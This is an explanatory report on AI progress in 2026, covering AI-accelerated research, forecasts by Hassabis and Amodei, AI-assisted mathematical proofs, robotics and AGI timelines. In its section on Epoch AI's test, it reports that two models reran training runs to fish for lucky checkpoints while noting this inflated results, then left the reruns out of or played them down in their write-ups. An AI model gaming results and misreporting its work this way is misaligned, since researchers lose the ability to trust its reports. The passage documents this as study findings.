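On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had written that it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) argues that both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research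 is heading.

That seems right, since the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. The announcement therefore should not count as independent confirmation of METR's estimate. METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024, whereas Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. Anthropic's stated reasons also included a forecast.

### What happens when people step back?

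Faster development with AI's help doesn't answer Hassabis's question of whether AI can build better AI without a person involved. Two studies in 2026 tested this more directly by giving models whole research projects.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a new training method. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips, but no internet access. It then compared their results with those of a recent method by human researchers, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method.

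Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. It also made training much slower. After Epoch AI adjusted for this and excluded improvements that broke the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Most of that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although they wrote in their working notes that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

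The models failed to find the method, and a researcher who relied on their reports would have had to repeat the checking, which adds to the slow, human part of the work. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, newer models whose training data probably included the paper, still did not match it. Astra came closest, presenting a partial version of the human method without citing a source. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

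Kirgis and colleagues tested a broader kind of research, in which the researcher also chooses how to measure success. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for computing and unrestricted web access. The original researchers then graded its papers as conference reviewers would.

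The agent did all the engineering without help, but its papers scored two and one out of six, both clear rejections. Its first ideas were often good and closely resembled the human researchers' ideas, but it discarded them after trying them on small or artificial datasets. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course, and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that people later found, it added caveats instead of redesigning the study. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

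Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They might also have favored their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped lead the study, acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI. But the work also failed the agent's own automated reviews dozens of times, so bias among the human reviewers probably did not decide the result.

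### Fast progress and weak invention

A company can double its pace with models that would fail both of these tests. METR measured the effect of AI working alongside hundreds of skilled people, who chose the problems and noticed when an approach had failed. Epoch AI and Kirgis's group tested agents without such people. Those agents were good at engineering but poor at judgement, and a researcher who has good judgement gains a great deal from fast engineering.

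METR's estimate also covers well-specified tasks, where progress may be easiest. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to improve quickly wherever a computer can score the result. Their example is making existing systems cheaper and faster to run, which companies already use agents for. Gains like these feed into the next model even if no AI has produced an original idea. Different dates may explain part of the contrast, since METR's data ran to October and included unreleased models, while Kirgis and colleagues used models released by the summer. But Astra and Fable 5.1 had trouble with a method that was not new to them, which suggests that a few months' difference does not explain everything.

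The disagreement is now about whether the acceleration can continue on engineering alone. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt it, though they concede that open-ended research may not be essential. Cotra warns that if each speed-up leads to the next, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But she also calculates that AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace, and continued acceleration would require even more growth. If models still need people to choose the problems, the acceleration should level off, and a later assessment like METR's would find a figure not far above two. A figure of four or five would mean that AI had learned to make those choices, or that they mattered less than Hassabis thought.

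## What might today's AI still lack?

Hassabis told the Davos audience that there "may be one or two missing ingredients" between current AI and AGI. He stressed the ability to come up with a question, theory or hypothesis, since existing systems only solved problems that people had already posed. At the end of the session he also mentioned research on continual learning, in which an AI keeps learning from new experience after its training has ended, and on world models, which an AI uses to predict what will happen next in its surroundings. He thought both would matter if self-improvement did not "deliver the goods on its own", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript.

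In another talk that week, Kahn reports, Hassabis listed several gaps: learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), an unofficial summary, reports that he told Bloomberg AGI might need a "small handful" of breakthroughs, fewer than five. His lists from that week contain more than five items, so he must have expected some breakthroughs to fill several gaps at once. That is plausible, because a system that kept learning would presumably also remember more.

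Hassabis was not certain that anything was missing. In July 2025 he had called it "kind of 50/50" whether AGI needed new ideas or scaling up existing methods would be enough, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. About half of his lab's resources were going to new ideas.

### Why a good question may be harder than its answer

Hassabis explained this most fully in the same interview. He said that all professional scientists are technically good, and that the great ones are set apart by taste, the sense of which question or experiment is worth pursuing. He expected AI to prove hard conjectures before it could propose good ones. He said it might "maybe eventually" solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, but he called it "far harder" to state a conjecture that a leading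 mathematician such as Terence Tao would find deep.

A good conjecture has to be difficult enough to matter, yet close enough to existing techniques that someone can test it. It should also teach researchers something whichever way it turns out. Hassabis described this as splitting the space of hypotheses in two. Information theory offers one way to make that precise. If researchers give a conjecture a probability *p* of being true, settling it provides on average

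H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. That is one bit when *p* is 0.5, but only 0.08 bits when *p* is 0.99.

However, much of a conjecture's value lies in what it connects, which neither this formula nor any other captures. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, was true, so by this measure a proof would tell them very little. Yet Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that hundreds of papers and books explore what follows from the hypothesis.

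This makes it hard to train an AI to ask good questions. Developers can reward a model for every proof that passes an automatic check, but no automatic check exists for whether a question is deep, and mathematicians may take decades to find out. Human ratings are an imperfect substitute. Govindan Rangarajan, director of the Indian Institute of Science, told Hassabis in February 2026 that training on such feedback tends to "average things out". He suggested apprenticing a model to a single master scientist instead. Hassabis thought machines would need to run experiments themselves, as graduate students do, according to the Indian Institute of Science's *Fireside Chat*.

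Zahavy (2026), a colleague of Hassabis's, made a related argument a week after Davos in *LLMs can't jump*. Zahavy divides discovery into finding patterns in data, deducing consequences and proposing new explanations, and argues that AI has mastered the first and is quickly mastering the second, but has no mechanism for the leap to a new explanation. The paper's case study is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Einstein had few observations to work from, so a system that makes discoveries by compressing data would have had little to compress.

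### The Einstein test

Hassabis had used relativity as an example of human creativity for some time, and in the Fridman interview he turned it into an experiment. Developers would give a system everything written up to 1900 and see whether it could come up with both special and general relativity. Inventing a game to match Go, his other standard example, would also count. He would look for several such successes, in more than one field, and would check for weaknesses with tens of thousands of ordinary cognitive tasks. A few hundred of the world's top experts might also spend a month or two looking for an obvious flaw.

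In February 2026 he gave a different version of the test, with a cut-off of 1911 and general relativity as the only goal. (The transcript mistakenly dates Einstein's theory to 1950 instead of 1915.) He thought AI was still a few years from passing it.

The later version is considerably easier because a system with a 1911 library would start with ideas that one with a 1900 library would have to find. Einstein published special relativity in 1905. Two years later he had the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and in 1911 he used it to predict that starlight bends near the Sun.

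Either version would be difficult to run fairly. A language model typically trains on about 20 trillion words, according to slides from an April lecture by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, published by French Tech Journal (2026). Far less text survives from before 1911, so a system might fail because it had too little to learn from. Later documents could also slip into the training data and give away the answer. The prompt could reveal too much as well, since a tester who asks for a theory of gravity compatible with special relativity has already supplied the question, which Hassabis considers the hardest part.

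### The mathematics of 2026

AI solved Millennium Prize problems much sooner than Hassabis's "maybe eventually" suggested. Williams recounts that OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations for flowing fluids, in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis implies that the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a number *x* is never wrong by much more than √*x* log *x*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

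In October, OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Earlier that month, the company had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The manuscripts solved or advanced 372 of these problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported.

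People had posed all of these problems, including the Riemann hypothesis 167 years earlier. The results therefore support Hassabis's prediction that AI would learn to prove great conjectures before it learned to propose them. They don't measure how far behind the second ability is, because giving a model problems to solve doesn't test whether it could have proposed good ones.

A hard proof can also require new theory, so answering a question isn't fully separate from asking new ones. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are "pretty sure" that solving it takes a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If so, the proof may contain some of the creativity that Hassabis thought was missing, but mathematicians can't yet tell. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable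 travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

It is also hard to say how much of the thinking was Claude's. Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have solved the problem alone, because Alpöge guided the work for months. Alpöge himself shares the credit with Claude. He says he started in a simpler area of mathematics, then moved to one where he thought two ideas might combine. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. So a person chose the direction, which is where Hassabis would expect people to be needed most.

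A less famous result is better evidence of original ideas from AI. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect all the points in a network with the smallest total length. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Researchers had sought such an algorithm for decades. The three wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Those ideas came from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the researchers' own work was to verify, simplify and clarify. The model found the approach as well as the details, though the question was still an old one.

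The limited evidence on how well AI chooses what to pursue is less favourable. Kirgis and colleagues tested a research agent that had good first ideas but abandoned them after weak trials, which looks like a failure of taste. In Epoch AI's test, models failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Hassabis had asked Fridman whether AI could have invented the transformer, the 2017 neural-network design behind modern language models. He thought that existing systems could make many small improvements to an idea but that none had clearly made a leap of that size. Both 2026 tests fit this view, but they were small, and neither asked a model to choose its own question from scratch.

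People also disagree about whether AI's skill in mathematics will spread to other work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of AI safety, who thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. Williams considers the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Even if Yudkowsky is right, the gap that Hassabis stressed most could remain, because nobody can quickly and definitely test whether a question is worth asking.

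### LeCun's objection

LeCun went much further than Hassabis at Davos that week. According to Kahn, LeCun said that "we're never going to get to human-level intelligence by training LLMs" (large language models), or by training on text alone. But LeCun wrote in his April slides that machines will eventually surpass humans, and his company, AMI Labs, is trying to build a different kind of AI.

His main argument concerns planning. To plan, a system must be able to predict the consequences of its actions. Suppose *s* is the current state of the world and *a* is a possible action. A world model is a function *f* that predicts the next state:

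s′ = f(s, a).

The system can imagine several series of actions, apply *f* to each action in turn, and choose the series that ends closest to its goal. A language model instead learns the probability of the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. LeCun says a model cannot learn from this what an action will do in the real world, so it cannot truly plan. At another Davos event, he called agents built on language models "a recipe for disaster", according to Stellar Moments.

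LeCun also argues that text contains too little about the physical world. The training set in his slides has 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or 90 trillion bytes, but he maintains that a four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT (The Next Web). AMI Labs therefore hopes to learn world models from video that predict what happens to objects and concepts, rather than every pixel. If someone pushes a glass off a table, for instance, a useful model should predict that the glass will break but need not predict where each splinter will land. By April the company had raised over $1 billion for this approach, according to Brown University (2026).

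As evidence, LeCun points out that language models can pass the bar exam and write code, yet there are no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere a person could. He thinks models succeed at language because "language is easy".

Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he disagreed with LeCun about language models. He also told Bloomberg that it was "clearly wrong" to call transformers a dead end, according to the unofficial summary. (Their better-known clash, in December 2025, was about whether intelligence can be general at all. Hassabis called LeCun "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported.) But Hassabis agrees that AI may need world models. His lab makes one, Genie 3, which turns a written prompt into a world that users can explore, although in February 2026 it stayed coherent for only a minute. He would combine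 world models with language models if necessary, while LeCun wants to replace language models.

Hassabis answered the argument about text more fully in a conversation at Stanford. McDowell (2026) published the transcript in June. Hassabis said that perhaps his only scientific surprise in 15 years had been how well transformers learned language from the internet without acting in the world. He suggested that language might be more grounded in reality than linguists had thought. The people who rate a model's answers during training may also pass on a little of their experience of the world. If either explanation is right, a model trained largely on text could learn more about consequences than LeCun allows.

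LeCun's argument about planning has a similar weakness. A model that accurately predicts the next line in a record of computer commands and their results must, in effect, predict what each command will do. Software agents can now complete some tasks that would take a skilled person many hours, which is hard to explain if they cannot plan at all. LeCun could reply that software is made of symbols, which language models handle well. His objection would then apply mainly to the physical world, and robots would be the best test of it.

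### Robots

In January, Hassabis told Bloomberg that a breakthrough in robotics was 18 months to two years away, or between July 2027 and January 2028. The unofficial summary lists three obstacles. Robots needed much better hands, as well as algorithms that worked better with little data. Developers found it far harder to generate artificial training data for physical tasks than for digital ones.

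Ten months later, robots had clearly improved. Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. It was a proof of concept, and factories are unusually predictable. Even 96% may be too low for a robot that works alone. If a job had 20 steps, and the robot had a 96% chance of completing each one regardless of the others, it would finish the job only 44% of the time (0.96²⁰).

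A test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis bears more directly on LeCun's claim, because it used general-purpose language models. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the firm had the models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that language models cannot predict the consequences of physical actions at all. But a simulation avoids many of the problems of real hands and objects, and even the best model failed more than a third of the time.

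LeCun's examples are more demanding. One was a robot that could clear a dinner table, according to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026). A home robot would have to do this with dishes it had never seen, in a room nobody had arranged for it. Neither the factory trial nor the simulation tested that. The gap in robotics has narrowed, and language models have been more useful there than LeCun's argument would suggest, but they have not yet produced the kind of robot he says is beyond them.

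### Memory, consistency and long plans

According to Heise, Hassabis said today's AI has a "goldfish brain". A model can search the internet, but what it finds does not change the model itself. Developers can let it keep notes and reread them later, but this helps more with facts than with skills, just as rereading yesterday's notes does not necessarily make an employee better at the job.

The mathematical results provide little evidence about this gap, because a model that has proved a difficult theorem is no better at the next one unless its developers train it again or give it the earlier proof to read. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads the development of Google's Gemini models, said in May 2026 that models still lacked the ability to learn from experience, although he would probably have called them AGI seven years earlier. This was an informed opinion rather than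 a measurement, and he gave it before that autumn's models were released. Frequent releases may make the problem less serious, since each new model can include what developers have learned since the last. They are less help to a hospital or laboratory that wants its AI to learn from its own daily work.

Today's AI can also be inconsistent, even when it produces great proofs. In February, Hassabis said that systems capable of winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad still sometimes made mistakes in elementary maths, Mathrubhumi reported. The sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts was this kind of mistake, though it affected only three of the 722. Hassabis wants a system without this unevenness, because people can hand over a whole task only if the AI is good at every part of it. A proof checker catches errors in mathematics automatically, but most other work has no comparable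 tool.

Hassabis also said in February that AI could plan over the short term but not the long term. Models now complete much longer software tasks than they did a few years ago, but METR's measure of this growth requires them to succeed only about half the time. Longer projects have gone less well, and the agent that Kirgis and colleagues tested soon gave up its most ambitious aims. The Riemann proof took months, and Alpöge decided where to look next.

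## How have the January forecasts held up?

Only one of the Davos forecasts is close to its deadline. Amodei said AI might be six to 12 months from doing most, maybe all, of what software engineers do, and the 12 months end on 20 January 2027. On the public evidence, AI could not yet do this by 5 December 2026. The other forecasts run to 2028 or beyond, so for now they can only be judged by whether events have moved towards them.

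| Forecast at Davos | Falls due | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI might do most, maybe all, of what software engineers do | 20 July 2026 to 20 January 2027 | Not yet true, with six weeks left |
| Amodei: Nobel-level AI by 2026 or 2027 won't prove "that far off" | End of 2027, or somewhat later | Open, with most progress in mathematics |
| Amodei: AI might be better than people at everything in one to two years, "maybe a little longer" | January 2027 to January 2028, or somewhat later | Open |
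| Hassabis: about a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade | End of 2030 | Open, but he now expects AGI sooner |
| Hassabis: AGI in five to ten years | January 2031 to January 2036 | Open, but he now expects AGI sooner |

Few of these forecasts can turn out strictly false, because Amodei hedged the one about engineers and a 50% chance is compatible with either outcome. A more useful test is how close the world has come to what each man described, and whether he has changed his mind since.

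### Software engineering

In January, AI was already doing 90% of the programming behind Anthropic's products, and in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that models now produced "most of the code at major AI companies". That alone does not fulfil his January forecast, which covered the whole job, not just writing code.

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how much of such work AI does alone. The figures cover its own research staff, many of whom build software, and OpenAI sells the agents in question. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

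By then, agents were doing more than writing code. They were good at finding faults in OpenAI's research infrastructure, and fewer people attended the office hours where teams helped colleagues with failing experiments. One team stopped holding office hours. Until June, agents had worked fewer total hours than the people in the research organisation. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, although that total includes time spent on bad ideas.

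Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

In a follow-up of 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents managed 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, adds that some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of agents a day, while OpenAI still described humans as "central to AI development".

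The 25% is stronger evidence against Amodei's forecast than the 46%, because the serving-code task is the closest of these to ordinary software engineering. The code has to run fast and reliably for many people.

The trend is more favourable to him. Success on the two-to-four-hour tasks rose by 23 percentage points in seven months, or about 3.3 points a month. At that rate it would reach roughly 56% by 20 January, which is literally "most" of them. But these tasks take at most half a working day, and researchers chose which ones to hand over. Their choices could bias the figure upwards, because people tend to delegate what they think an agent can do, or downwards, because they delegate harder work as they grow more ambitious. For its September figures, OpenAI also used an AI to judge whether tasks had succeeded and left out the uncertain cases.

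Two studies looked at programmers outside the leading AI companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that AI can greatly increase the amount of acceptable code, but weaker evidence that useful work doubled. Developers under such an order can split one change into two, and a firm reverses only the mistakes it notices.

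Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked further along the process. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of what could produce such a gap. Suppose AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and leaves all the other work on a release unchanged. If coding used to take a share *p* of the time, releases come 1.3 times as fast when

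1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/2.8) = 1.3,

which gives a *p* of about 0.36. The two figures would therefore fit a job in which coding took a little over a third of the time and AI had barely touched the rest. That is only an illustration, since 180% is the top of the range and some of the extra code may have been code nobody needed. Still, if AI were doing most of the job from end to end, releases should have risen by much more than 30%.

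Amodei was right about code but, so far, too early about the job, though perhaps not by much. When a success rate doubles in seven months, a verdict reached in December can look dated by the following summer, and the companies have stronger models in-house than they sell. Outsiders may also find the next stage harder to follow. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

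### Powerful AI by January 2028

Amodei's broader forecast has held up best in mathematics. A system that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a feat that would make any mathematician famous, arrived within the dates he gave in Paris. But his definition of powerful AI covers most relevant fields and projects that last for months, and Kirgis and colleagues found that AI still does badly at open-ended research.

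OpenAI's plans also suggest a somewhat later date. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, two months after Amodei's one-to-two-year window ends. This researcher would work under human supervision and mainly in one field, so it would fall well short of his "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A target is not quite a forecast, though, and OpenAI says it met its previous target on time.

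Amodei also set himself a test in Paris, a gain of 50% or 100% in the productivity of AI development by the end of 2025. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic suggests that the company had passed this test by October 2026, but it is harder to tell whether it had done so by the deadline.

In his June essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws, the observed link between computing power and capability, held for "only a year or two longer". He gave the same interval at Davos, but counted from June it ends in mid-2028 instead of January 2028, so his dates slipped by another five months, much as they had between Paris and Davos. He seems to have become more confident, however. In January he saw a "decent chance" of powerful AI in one to two years, and in June he called it likely, provided that scaling continued.

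### Hassabis's revisions

Hassabis changed his estimate several times during 2026, and by much more than Amodei did. In February he told an AI summit in Delhi that AGI was on the horizon, "maybe in the next five to eight years" (Business Today, 2026), which cut two years off the far end of his Davos range. Outlook Business' *AGI among Most Momentous Periods in Human History, Requires Careful Navigation* quotes him using very similar language that year, but with the estimate "maybe within the next five years". In April, on the podcast 20VC, he gave "a very good chance" of AGI within five years, according to a transcript on the website Versolexis.

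Speaking at Stanford in May, in the week of Google's developer conference, Hassabis said AGI was only a few years away, in about 2030 "plus or minus a year". (The machine-made transcript that McDowell published has "20, 30" for "2030".) He said several technologies he had thought "a bit further out" had turned out to be ready, singling out agents and their use of tools. A few days later, Axios' *DeepMind CEO* reported that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now saw 2029 as a possibility. He described coding agents as "soft self-improvement", because they made engineers much more productive but did not yet improve themselves.

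Press accounts often also cite a forecast of "three to five years" from June. The Paper, a Chinese news outlet, attributes it to the Stanford conversation, which the university published on 18 June. The figure was probably converted from "2030 plus or minus a year", which in mid-2026 was three to five years away. If so, the June forecast restates the May one, and counting them separately adds a revision he didn't make.

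On 14 July Hassabis called AGI "probably only a few short years away", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In October he told Ben Cohen of *The Wall Street Journal* that he expected it within two to three years. "It's soon," he said. "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Kanchwala puts this at roughly 2028 or 2029 in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, and notes that news outlets disagree about what Hassabis had said before.

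Hassabis's October forecast contradicts one he gave at Davos. If AGI arrives by late 2029, "five to 10 years" from January 2026 will have been too long by more than a year. An arrival in late 2029 would also be later than Amodei's one to two years, even with a little extra. But it would fit what Hassabis told Kantrowitz in January 2025, when "three to five years" meant 2028 to 2030. Over 21 months, his predicted dates moved later and then earlier again, which headlines comparing only his last two statements leave out.

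Part of the change may come from how Hassabis defines AGI. At Davos, he required physical intelligence as well as the highest creativity. In July, Axios described his AGI as a system with all the cognitive powers of the human brain, and Kanchwala's account of the October interview is similar, but neither mentions robots. He has not said that he dropped the physical requirement, but AGI should arrive sooner without it. He still included the Einstein test in October, so he had not lowered the standard for original thought.

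He also had a reason to stress how soon AGI might come. He told Axios in May that he had chosen some terms that were "a little bit provocative", such as "the foothills of the singularity", to get governments and economists to prepare. That motive doesn't make the dates insincere. At Stanford he complained that some of his peers were "way too certain" in their statements, and he called the uncertainty about what AI would do to society "huge".

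### How far the gap has closed

The two men's forecasts are now much closer together, mainly because Hassabis moved his earlier. In January, the middle of Amodei's one-to-two-year range was July 2027, three years before Hassabis's forecast if we place his even odds in the middle of 2030. The middle of Amodei's range is now December 2027, counting from June, and the middle of Hassabis's is April 2029, counting from October. The gap has shrunk from 36 months to 16, with Hassabis moving 15 months earlier and Amodei five months later.

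These figures are rough because the middle of a range is not necessarily the date a person thinks most likely, and because Amodei made his June forecast before the faster progress he described in September. If he has shortened his estimate since then, the gap is wider than 16 months. The direction is still clear enough, especially as Hassabis's other Davos figure, five to ten years, would put him even further from Amodei in January.

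The agreement between Hassabis and Amodei is easy to overstate. As Kanchwala notes, Startup Fortune set Hassabis's October forecast beside Amodei's remark that AI might be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks in two to three years. But Amodei made that remark in January 2025, so his range ends in January 2028, before Hassabis's begins.

The end of 2030 will give a fairer comparison than the next two years, but it will test Amodei's forecast more than Hassabis's. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Hassabis's 50% scores (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 whether or not AGI arrives in time. Suppose Amodei's "very strong chance" in the next few years means 90% by the same date. He would score 0.01 if powerful AI arrived and 0.81 if it did not.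 On average, his forecast would score better than Hassabis's only if the true chance was above 70%. One outcome cannot settle which man judged the odds better.

### What other forecasters expect

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, also moved closer to Amodei in the autumn. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published on 10 November, reports that all of its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. Previously, even the author with the shortest timeline gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. They also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. That milestone is close to powerful AI, and Amodei's one to two years end at almost exactly that date, so his January forecast now seems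 to have roughly even odds by their estimates.

The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026). Earlier in the year, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews many AI researchers, thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The 2030 forecast is the better comparison with Hassabis, and it is slightly later than Hassabis's October estimate.

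These changes of mind are not independent, so three groups shortening their timelines in one month is weaker evidence than it would be if each had separate reasons. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research, and Patel was struck by how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. If the faster research turns out to depend on people choosing the problems, or if skill at proofs doesn't spread to other fields, several forecasters will have been wrong for the same reason.

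Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, was much less impressed by the same autumn's developments. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), which Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Hassabis's even odds in January imply about a one-in-three chance of AGI by the end of 2028, if the chance is the same each year. Erdil is therefore more cautious now than Hassabis was at Davos, though full automation is a harder milestone than AGI, because AI may be able to do a job years before anyone has built enough machines, or changed enough workplaces, for it to do that job everywhere.

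The most distant dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those who answered on the assumption that this will happen this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) said 2047. Without that assumption, the dates could only be later.

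This milestone is easier than Amodei's or Hassabis's in one respect, because it requires the skill of a 90th-percentile lawyer, for example, rather than a Nobel laureate. But the word "every" makes it harder. AI could overtake the best programmers and mathematicians and still fail the test because it remained unreliable in one occupation, so the date depends on the slowest case. This probably explains some of the gap with the AI Futures Project's 2027 milestone, which concerns a single profession. It can't explain the gap between the panel and Hassabis, because he expects a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities about 20 years sooner, and such a system should be able to do all of these jobs.

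Timing may explain more of the gap. The panel answered in April and May, before progress sped up in the summer and before the autumn's proofs, and Hassabis himself was still saying 2030 then. But his forecast and the panel's were already nearly two decades apart that spring, when both had much the same public evidence.

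## What is the "technological adolescence"?

The "technological adolescence" is the stage at which a civilisation has gained the power to destroy itself but may not yet have the judgement to avoid doing so. Amodei borrowed the phrase from the film *Contact* to explain at Davos how he thought about AI. He also adapted it for the title of the essay he was previewing, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he published on 26 January 2026. The essay describes five dangers and proposes defences against the first four.

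### The question from *Contact*

The film is based on a novel by the astronomer Carl Sagan. Its main character has detected the first radio signal from aliens, and an international panel is deciding whether to send her to meet them. The panel asks what one question she would ask them. As Amodei quotes it, she would ask "how did you survive this technological adolescence without destroying yourself?" He told the Davos audience that he had seen the film about 20 years earlier and that the line had stuck with him. Hassabis said it was one of his favourite films too.

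Sagan had used the phrase in 1978, when he wrote in *Smithsonian Magazine* that a single message from space would show that "it is possible to live through technological adolescence", according to Reality Sandwich's *Techno-Adolescence and Type I Civilizations*. Even a message without advice would show this, because its senders must have survived long enough to send it, but Amodei also wanted advice on how to survive.

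On stage, Amodei listed five worries: losing control of highly autonomous systems that are smarter than any human; misuse of AI by individuals, for example for bioterrorism; misuse by states, especially China under its Communist Party and other authoritarian governments; economic disruption; and risks nobody had thought of yet. He said the last might be the hardest to deal with.

### The "country of geniuses"

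In the essay, Amodei asks readers to imagine that they are the national security adviser of a major state in about 2027. A new country has just appeared, and each of its 50 million inhabitants is much more capable than any Nobel laureate. (In Paris he had put the population at ten million.) They think ten times as fast as anyone else, so they can do the work of 500 million such people thinking at normal speed. Amodei thinks a competent adviser might call this "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century".

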